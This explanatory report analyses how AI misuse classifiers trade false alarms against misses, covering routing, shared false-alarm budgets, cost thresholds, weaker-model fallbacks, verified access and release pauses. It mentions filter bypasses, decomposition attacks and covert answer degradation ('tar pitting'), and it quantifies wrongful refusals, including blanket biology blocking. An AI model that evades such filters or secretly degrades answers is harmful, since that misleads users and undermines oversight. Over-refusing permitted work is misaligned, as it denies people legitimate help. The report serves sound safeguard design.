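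OpenAI kept this arrangement for the GPT-5.6 models of July 2026. In a summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the security company NeuralTrust describes a fast classifier that checks every conversation for cybersecurity and biology topics, followed by a reasoning model. The two larger models also have classifiers that read internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. If these classifiers find signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or continue. A false alarm at the first stage then means a short wait for the user.

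### Routing and the penetration rate

Fingerprint searches have long used routing. Brauckmann and Busch describe systems that sort fingerprints by their overall pattern, such as a whorl, an arch or a loop to the left or right. If a new print has a whorl, the system compares it only with other whorls.

*Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) defines two measures for this. The penetration rate is the average share of the database that the system searches. A binning error occurs when the system puts two prints of the same finger in different groups, so it never compares them. Dividing the database into more groups lowers the penetration rate but makes binning errors more likely.

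Wayman (1999), in *Error rate equations for the general biometric system*, derived equations for the errors of such systems by assuming that all errors are independent. Under that assumption, the effect of routing on a category list is easy to calculate. Let N be the number of categories, p the penetration rate, b the share of prohibited messages for which the router leaves out the right category, and m the miss rate of the right detector. P_1 is the per-category false-alarm rate, as before. Then

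overall false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − P_1)^(pN)

miss rate = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m)

If the router picks 4 of 80 categories for each message, the penetration rate is 5%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per category, the overall false-alarm rate falls from 7.7% to 0.4%. But if the router leaves out the right category, that category's detector doesn't run, and the system misses the message unless one of the four chosen detectors happens to flag it. If each detector has a miss rate of 5% and the router makes mistakes on 3% of prohibited messages, the system misses 7.9% of them.

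Those extra misses can still be worth accepting if the operator would otherwise have to raise the thresholds. In the normal model with a separation of 4, checking all 80 categories while holding overall false alarms to 1% meant missing 37% of prohibited messages. With only four categories to check, each detector may wrongly flag 0.25% of the messages it checks, and it misses 12% of the prohibited ones. The router could lose about 28% of prohibited messages before the system did worse than one that checks all 80 categories.

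This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. A router picks the four categories that the message most resembles, which are also the ones most likely to raise a false alarm. If the chosen detectors wrongly flag 1% of the harmless messages they receive instead of 0.1%, the overall false-alarm rate is 3.9%, almost ten times the first estimate.

Drozdowski and colleagues' example with men and women shows the same effect. With equal numbers of each sex enrolled, searching only people of the same sex halves the comparisons but lowers the false positive rate only from 5.4% to 4.9%, because comparisons between men and women rarely caused errors. Wayman left correlated errors for future study.

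Binning errors tend to happen at the boundaries between groups. Brauckmann and Busch discuss sorting three-dimensional face scans by measurements such as the distance between two points. A face close to a boundary may fall into one group in one scan and the neighbouring group in the next. Searching the neighbouring groups as well can help, but it requires more comparisons. A message router could do the same by also selecting closely related categories. Going from four categories to eight would raise the overall false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.8% in the independent case, which would be worthwhile if it prevented enough routing mistakes.

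### Jev-Guard

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured routing over a list of 73 policies in October. The model checks actions an AI agent is about to take, such as sending a document to an outside address. The policies form a tree with four main branches: content moderation, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. The model picks one branch at each fork until it reaches a single policy, then judges the action by that policy alone, so the penetration rate is one in 73, or 1.4%.

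The model reached the right policy in 93.1% of 1,000 test cases. When it chose among all 73 policies in a single step, it was right in 92.4%, and the difference could easily be chance. The cybersecurity branch accounted for 61 of the 69 errors. The model misclassified almost one in five cybersecurity cases, compared with about 1% of the others.

Many of the other cases were easy because the software that calls Jev-Guard has to specify the type of check. In 488 of the 1,000 cases, that specification included the law or company policy to apply. A filter for chat messages would have to work out the subject from the message, so it would probably make more routing mistakes.

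Hu and colleagues also compared routing with putting all 73 policies in one prompt. The table covers the 86 test cases labeled safe or unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe cases missed, out of 50 | Safe cases wrongly flagged, out of 36 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to one policy | 28 | 1 | 205 ms |
| All policies in one prompt | 11 | 7 | 725 ms |

This looks like the trade the equations predict, with fewer false alarms and more misses. But routing mistakes caused few of the misses. When the researchers gave the model the correct policy for every case, it judged 58 of the 86 correctly, only one more than with routing. In legal compliance, the router chose the right policy in all 41 cases, yet the model judged 18 correctly, compared with 33 when it was given all the policies.

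So most of the harm came after routing, when the model reviewed an action under a single policy. Hu and colleagues don't identify the cause. In the SafePyramid test, judging one rule at a time greatly helped one classifier, so a narrow prompt doesn't always hurt performance. The sample is also small, and the prompt with all the policies was longer than anything in Jev-Guard's latest round of training.

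In a separate test of 200 cases, reordering the tree's branches changed nothing, but adding a level lowered routing accuracy from 95% to 86%. All the new mistakes were in cybersecurity, where correct cases fell from 40 to 22 out of 50. Each level adds a choice that can go wrong. If every choice were right 95% of the time, three in a row would all be right only 86% of the time.

The researchers also edited the labels that the model chooses from, without retraining it. It classified all 24 test actions correctly after they added a category, but when they split one, it failed on all four actions that depended on the new distinction, such as labelling reading a file of passwords as harmless instead of as "password file access". Both tests are very small, but they suggest that an operator who splits a category should test the new halves separately, because an average over all messages could hide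 the failure.

### Automatic decisions and human review

A person can be the last stage of a cascade. NIST's face recognition tests distinguish identification, in which the software acts on a threshold alone, from investigation, in which a person examines a list of candidates. In NIST's 2021 results, a strict threshold caused many more misses than a list of candidates did.

A misuse classifier can block messages automatically or flag them for moderators to review before anything happens to the user. With review, the operator can set a lower threshold, because a false alarm takes up a moderator's time instead of causing a refusal. Martin counts reviewers' time as part of a biometric system's cost, along with hardware and power, and notes that the amount of time depends on the system's accuracy.

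On a service with a million messages a day, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes two minutes to review, that adds up to about 33 hours of work, enough for about four full-time moderators. At a rate of 1%, as in the cascade whose second filter struggles with hard messages, the service would need about 42 moderators.

An operator can cap this workload by having moderators read a fixed number of messages each day, starting with the most suspicious. When the category list grows, the workload stays the same, but harmless messages that score high in the new categories take the place of some prohibited messages, which moderators then never read. Raising a threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the system miss more prohibited messages.

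Moderators are also too slow to approve answers in a live conversation, so human review is more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether to close an account. OpenAI blocks biological content automatically, with protections that cover all traffic to its ChatGPT agent. It also uses automated and human review to find users who repeatedly ask for such content, and can ban them and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

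The calculation with 2% and 20% applies to moderators too, because they see mostly the hardest messages.

### Evidence from many requests

A weak classifier can still be useful if a person has to make many requests to do serious harm. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post from an AI safety organisation, gives an example. The operator can afford to have people read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a biology service, and for someone seeking a biological weapon, each request has only a 5% chance of being among them. If that person needs 100 requests and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one detection is

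1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

This is the same accumulation formula, applied to correct alarms instead of false ones. Here it helps the operator, because one confirmed detection is enough to ban the user and call the authorities.

The result depends heavily on the number of requests: the probability is 79% with 30 requests, 40% with 10, and 5% with one. Redwood Research assumes that real help with a biological weapon would take hundreds of requests or more. According to OpenAI's analysis, a person seeking such help would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months. For other harms, such as revealing a home address, one answer may be enough, so the operator may have only one chance to prevent them.

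Redwood Research also estimates that if 200 people tried, about one would finish all 100 requests undetected. Redwood suggests tightening the system, or closing the service, if more than three investigations are open at once.

The more serious problem is that one person's requests aren't independent. They usually concern the same project and use the same vocabulary, so if the classifier misses one, it will probably miss the next for the same reason. Suppose half of the people seeking a weapon ask about something the classifier recognises 10% of the time, and the other half ask about something it has never learned to recognise. The average detection rate per request is still 5%. After 100 requests each, the classifier has caught practically everyone in the first half and nobody in the second. That is about 50% of people overall, instead of the 99.4% it would catch if every request had an independent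 5% chance of detection.

An operator who knows only the average rate per request can't tell these two situations apart. A better test would follow whole projects, each including all the requests one person would make, and count how many projects raise at least one alarm. Redwood Research proposes a similar test, in which testers who know biology and AI try to get through about 50 varied requests without detection.

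False alarms also accumulate over requests. At an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and one who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. A longer list makes this worse because every message is checked against every category. With 14 independent detectors at 0.1% each, 100 messages involve 1,400 checks, and 75% of harmless users would have at least one false alarm. With 80 such detectors, practically all harmless users would have at least one.

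This is why Redwood Research has a person confirm each case before a ban. An operator could also wait for several alarms before banning a user. The table assumes that each user sends 100 independent messages and that the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless messages and 5% of prohibited ones.

| Alarms required | Harmless users selected | Misusers selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 96.3% |
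| 3 | 0.015% | 88.2% |

Requiring three alarms instead of one reduces the number of harmless users selected more than 600-fold and loses only about a ninth of the misusers. The 600-fold figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but they cluster on people whose work is close to a prohibited subject.

Suppose 1% of harmless users are biologists, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their messages. The rate for everyone else is 0.05%, so the average is still 0.1%. 88% of the biologists reach three alarms, the same share as the misusers. Of all harmless users, 0.88% reach three alarms, almost 60 times the figure in the table, and nearly all of those who do are biologists. Raising the number of alarms required wouldn't separate the biologists from the misusers, because their alarms arrive at the same rate. The operator would need other evidence, such as the content of the flagged messages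 read together or proof that the user works in a laboratory.

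## Choosing thresholds and responses for each category

An operator can set thresholds differently for different categories. Users rarely care which category caused a false alarm, so the operator can limit the total number of false alarms across all categories and allow more of them where a miss would do the most damage.

### A shared false-alarm budget

Suppose an operator with 20 categories accepts false alarms on 0.5% of harmless messages, or 5,000 in every million. If the operator splits this equally, each category can wrongly flag 0.025%, or 250 messages. If three of the categories cover catastrophic harms, the operator could allow each of those 0.1% instead, for a total of 0.3%. That would leave 0.2% for the other 17, or about 0.012% each.

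The table shows how this affects misses in the normal model with a separation of 4. The last row drops the other 17 categories.

| Split | False alarms per catastrophic category | Misses in those categories | False alarms per other category | Misses in those categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.025% | 30% | 0.025% | 30% |
| Unequal | 0.1% | 18% | 0.012% | 37% |
| Catastrophic only | 0.167% | 14% | – | No filter |

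The overall false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.5%, the sum of the shares. If overlap keeps it lower, the operator can hand out the remainder.

At the best split, allowing one more false alarm would prevent the same amount of harm in every category. If allowing one more under "weapons" would prevent more harm than allowing one more under "spam", the operator should move some of the allowance from spam to weapons. In the normal model, the unequal split above is best if, without a filter, each catastrophic category would cause about ten times as much total harm as each of the others. Total harm is the number of harmful requests multiplied by the damage each one does, so a very rare catastrophe shouldn't automatically get the largest share.

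### Weighing harm against wrong refusals

The budget still needs a justification. Whether to set it at 0.5% rather than 0.1% or 2% depends on how much damage answering a harmful request does compared with refusing a harmless one.

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, H the cost of answering it if it is, and R the cost of refusing it if it isn't. Answering has an expected cost of p × H, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Refusing is cheaper when p × H > (1 − p) × R, which gives

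p > R / (R + H)

If we measure damage in wrong refusals, R = 1. If answering an abusive request does as much damage as 4 wrong refusals, the operator should refuse when the probability of harm is above 20%. If helping with a fraud does as much damage as 99, the threshold is 1%. For a catastrophic harm that does as much damage as 9,999, the threshold is 0.01%, and the operator should be willing to refuse almost 10,000 harmless messages to stop one harmful one. R can vary too, since wrongly refusing someone who asks about an overdose may do far more damage than wrongly refusing a request for a joke.

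The rule works only if p matches the real probability in the operator's own traffic. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples may give a message a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. That is below the fraud threshold of 1%, so the operator should answer the message.

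With several categories, the operator adds up the expected harms. If a message can fall under at most one of them, refusing is cheaper when

p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … > (1 − p₁ − p₂ − …) × R

The combined rule differs from separate thresholds joined by "or". Suppose a message has a 0.6% chance of being fraud and a 0.6% chance of being a request for hacking help, and answering either would do 99 units of harm. Neither probability reaches the 1% threshold, so the "or" system answers. The combined rule refuses, because the expected harm is 1.19 from answering and 0.99 from refusing. With the same harms and probabilities, the combined rule refuses every message the "or" system refuses, plus some that are slightly suspicious in several ways.

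The combined rule is better in principle but easier to get wrong. If both detectors reacted to the same ambiguous word, their probabilities may reflect the same uncertainty, and adding them counts it twice. Separate thresholds don't need probabilities, because the operator can set each one by counting false alarms on harmless messages.

If the cost rule flags more harmless messages than the budget allows, the operator can raise R for every category until the total is within budget. Doubling R would raise the three thresholds from 20%, 1% and 0.01% to about 33%, 2% and 0.02%. Adding a category then makes the others less strict only if the operator keeps the same budget.

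The rule gives the least guidance for catastrophic harms. An estimate of H could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a classifier would need an enormous amount of data to distinguish a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. If H is high enough and the classifier can't distinguish dangerous questions from ordinary ones, following the rule means refusing nearly every question on the subject.

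Anthropic did roughly that with biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and dangerous tasks can look like ordinary research. For instance, growing a live pathogen is a normal step in making some vaccines.

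Attempts to get around a filter are another reason to set a low threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly safer may then unlock only requests in this margin, not dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that more users' requests would be wrongly refused.

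### Short lists and long lists

If all categories share one limit on false alarms, the obvious way to stay within it is to filter only for severe harms. The company then relies on the assistant's own training to handle other misuse, or acts later against users who break the rules.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop advanced models, limits its brief on preventing biological misuse to severe, large-scale harm, such as the creation and use of a bioweapon, because its members' safety frameworks focus on risks of that size. The Forum warns that filters may block many legitimate scientific queries, which is a reason to reserve strict filters for the worst harms. But the brief isn't an argument for dropping other filters, because it doesn't cover lesser harms and the Forum doesn't claim to know the ideal combination of safeguards.

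Anthropic also states a narrow scope for its strictest filters. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November 2026 version, describes "robust safeguards" in two fields, cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 also had other defences, including training to decline dangerous requests and later analysis of misuse patterns.

A short list has practical advantages beyond the budget. Experts can write each definition carefully, testers can concentrate their attempts to break the filter, and users can learn what the service won't do. But even a two-entry list can be very broad. "Biology" was one subject on Fable 5's list, and at launch it covered requests from students and patients as well as from people seeking weapons.

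An operator can also get most of the benefit of dropping categories by dividing the budget unequally while keeping every filter. In the table above, switching from an equal to an unequal split reduces misses in the catastrophic categories from 30% to 18%. Dropping the other 17 categories reduces them only to 14%.

Moderate harms also add up. Suppose each catastrophic category would cause 10 units of harm without a filter, and each of the others 1 unit. The three catastrophic categories would then account for 30 units, and the other 17 categories for 17 units. Dropping the 17 filters prevents about 1.1 more units of catastrophic harm but allows about 10.7 more units of other harm.

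The short list is better only if the assistant itself refuses at least about 89% of the moderate requests, which would leave the filters little to catch. The weights in this calculation are invented, and it assumes that people seeking catastrophic help always get past the assistant's own refusals. Still, it shows that the disagreement is mostly about how well the assistant's training handles fraud and harassment. Someone who trusts that training should prefer a shorter list than someone who doesn't.

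Later enforcement can't replace a filter when a single answer is enough to cause the harm, such as one that reveals a home address. Leaving a harm off the list can also mean that nobody measures it, since moderators mostly see what the filters flag.

The law may determine some of these choices. Many countries prohibit sexual images of children, so an operator can't drop that category even if its false alarms are burdensome. Government action can also change the consequences of a miss. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

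Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, so the extra harm from that miss was probably small. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding work more often. This would look like a poor trade-off if H, the harm from a miss, counted only harm to the public, but it looks more reasonable if H also includes nearly three weeks without the product.

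### Responses other than refusal

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the user afterwards. An operator who can't make the classifier more accurate may still be able to make its mistakes less harmful.

| Response to an alarm | What a harmless user loses | What a misuser still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Partial answer | Practical detail | General knowledge |
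| Warning | A little time | The whole answer |
| Weaker model | Some quality | Whatever that model can provide |
| Later review | Some privacy | The whole answer, until a ban |
| Request for credentials | Time and privacy, or the answer if they have none | Nothing, unless the credentials pass |

A partial answer suits a student who wants to know how a toxin works but doesn't need the steps for producing it. It reduces the harm of false alarms more for beginners than for specialists, who usually need the detail. It is still vulnerable to a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a dangerous question into several ordinary ones and combines the answers.

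A warning barely inconveniences a harmless user, but it won't stop someone who intends harm. It is more useful for preventing accidents, such as mixing two cleaning products. Later review is the only response in the table that reduces the harm from misses, because it can catch some misuse that the blocking filter let through.

Anthropic's usual response to a flagged message in Fable is to send it to a weaker model, which is a compromise between answering and refusing. According to Anthropic, flagged cybersecurity queries to Fable 5.2 go to Claude Opus 4.8 in most applications, and flagged biology queries go to Claude Opus 5. Users still get an answer from a capable model, but people seeking a weapon get less help than Fable could give.

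Being able to switch users to a weaker model changes the thresholds. In the fraud example, a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and helping a fraudster does 99. If switching a harmless user to the weaker model does only 0.2 units of harm, and the weaker model's help to a fraudster does 9, the operator minimizes expected harm by answering normally when the probability of fraud is below about 0.2%, switching to the weaker model between 0.2% and 8%, and refusing above 8%. When refusal was the only alternative to answering normally, the single threshold was 1%.

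When each false alarm does less harm, more of them are acceptable. An operator who replaces refusals with a weaker model should therefore expect a larger share of harmless messages to be affected, but this doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. Some misuse will also no longer be refused, because messages scored between 1% and 8% now get a weaker answer instead of no answer.

A system can also respond to suspected misuse by slowing its answers or making them worse without telling the user. The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists this as an experimental safeguard called tar pitting. A misuser doesn't learn that the attempt has failed, so they have less reason to rephrase it. But a secret false alarm may be worse than a refusal for a harmless user, who may rely on a bad answer.

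Anthropic tried a related approach when it launched Fable 5, but changed course after it was criticized for quietly downgrading certain requests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's explanation that invisible safeguards can be narrower and have very few false positives. Visible ones are easier to get around, so the classifier has to cover more. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and accepted that the visible safeguard would flag more legitimate machine-learning work. The change therefore led to more false alarms, but made each one easier to notice and work around.

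### Access for verified users

No threshold can separate a system administrator from an intruder who asks the same question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking who is asking. A classifier assigns the assistant's answer to a risk category, and the system releases the answer only if the user has the credentials the category requires.

Wybitul suggests starting with two categories. Standard content, such as everyday questions and general programming, would need no verification. High-risk content, such as advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, would require proof that the user belongs to a suitable institution. A third party would check the user's work email address and confirm the affiliation.

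The response would depend on the classifier's confidence and whether the user was verified. If an answer clearly belonged to the high-risk category, the assistant would refuse to give it to an unverified user and explain which credentials were necessary. In borderline cases, the assistant would continue, and the system would log the exchange for review. Verified users would get the answer, and the system would log the exchange in the background. The assistant would still refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

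Verification can improve decisions about both verified and unverified users. Suppose a service receives 10,000 virology requests a month and 100 of them are harmful. If it can't tell the users apart, each request has a 1% chance of being harmful, and blocking them all refuses 9,900 harmless requests. Now suppose the users who sent 9,000 of the harmless requests get verified and none of the misusers do. The service can answer those 9,000 requests. Of the remaining 1,000, 10% are harmful, so refusing them is much easier to justify.

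That benefit shrinks quickly if credentials reach the wrong people. If one misuser sends ten of the harmful requests from a stolen verified account, about 0.1% of verified requests are harmful. That rate is low enough to answer the requests if the harm is like the fraud in the earlier example, but ten times the threshold for a catastrophic harm. The Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions stolen identities as a weakness, along with friction, loss of privacy and the exclusion of legitimate anonymous users.

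Wybitul's proposal is conceptual and reports no experiment. It also needs an accurate classifier, because the system checks credentials only if it recognises the subject. One suggestion is to build small expert modules for risky subjects into the assistant itself, so that using the virology module would trigger the check. It is not yet known whether this works in large models. Verification makes false alarms less of a problem for people who can get verified, but an unverified user whose dangerous request goes unrecognised still gets an answer.

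Anthropic now offers something similar on a commercial scale. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations working on beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a separate verification programme for each field.

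This is coarser than Wybitul's design, which would check credentials for each answer, but it solves the same problem, since the operator no longer needs a single threshold that suits both a pharmaceutical laboratory and an anonymous user. It does least for people who have a good reason to ask but no organisation behind them, such as students or patients.

### Recent evidence on wrongful refusals

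Public figures on Fable's false alarms are incomplete, but they cover real use. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, including correct alarms. The company's earlier figure of 0.05% for its constitutional classifiers is a share of traffic, not sessions, so the two aren't directly comparable. If each session had 100 exchanges and errors were independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect 4.9% of sessions. With ten exchanges per session, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of exchanges.

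In August, Anthropic reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85% in its own tests. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. If the new version missed nothing that the old one correctly flagged, at least about 85% of the original fallbacks were unnecessary.

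This is some of the best evidence that false alarms depend on how categories are defined as well as how many there are. Biology stayed on the list, yet its false alarms fell sharply. But Anthropic reported the fall in fallbacks without a matching figure for misses, and the word "generally" allows for some increase in misses. The change also mainly helped people with health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

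Comparing Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 gives a rough idea of how much the newer safeguards reduce performance on scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks for AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point difference is small and may be partly due to chance. It is also an average over the whole test, so the loss could be much larger on biology tasks.

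Independent tests of other guard models use far more prompts than most tests do, but still too few to check a budget like the one above. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, tested each model on 7,232 prompts. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 of them, WildGuardTest 1,699 and XSTest the other 450. About 93% of the ToxicChat prompts, or roughly 4,700, are harmless. A category with a false-alarm rate of 0.025% would wrongly flag only about one of them.

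Artificial Analysis advises operators to favor whichever error does less harm in their product. It suggests a permissive filter for consumer chat and creative tools, and a restrictive one for clinical tools and child safety. This agrees with the cost rule, but people often use a general assistant for both creative work and medical advice in the same conversation, so it may need different thresholds for different categories.

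### Holding back a release

Sometimes no threshold is acceptable, because a strict filter would block too much harmless use and a lenient one would miss too much misuse. The operator can then withhold the model until the classifier improves. Anthropic rejected this option for Fable 5, on the grounds that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

By November, Anthropic had chosen differently. Its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Existing models, including Fable 5.2, stayed available. Amodei's essay also argues that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the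 safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

The release pause is separate from the delay in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) puts that delay at six weeks or more. The delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, which could help the classifiers.

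The cost rule may explain why a company would release one model with a very broad filter and hold back the next. A more capable model can do more damage when misused, so H rises. If H rose from 9,999 to 99,999, the threshold for refusing would fall from 0.01% to 0.001%, and an unchanged classifier would have to block many more harmless messages. At some point the filter would block so much that the company would gain little by releasing the model instead of waiting for a better classifier. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not Amodei's stated reasoning.

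The false alarms that Anthropic has described in most detail came from cybersecurity and biology, two broad subjects already on Fable 5's list at launch, so the pause doesn't show that a longer category list had made the classifiers worse either.
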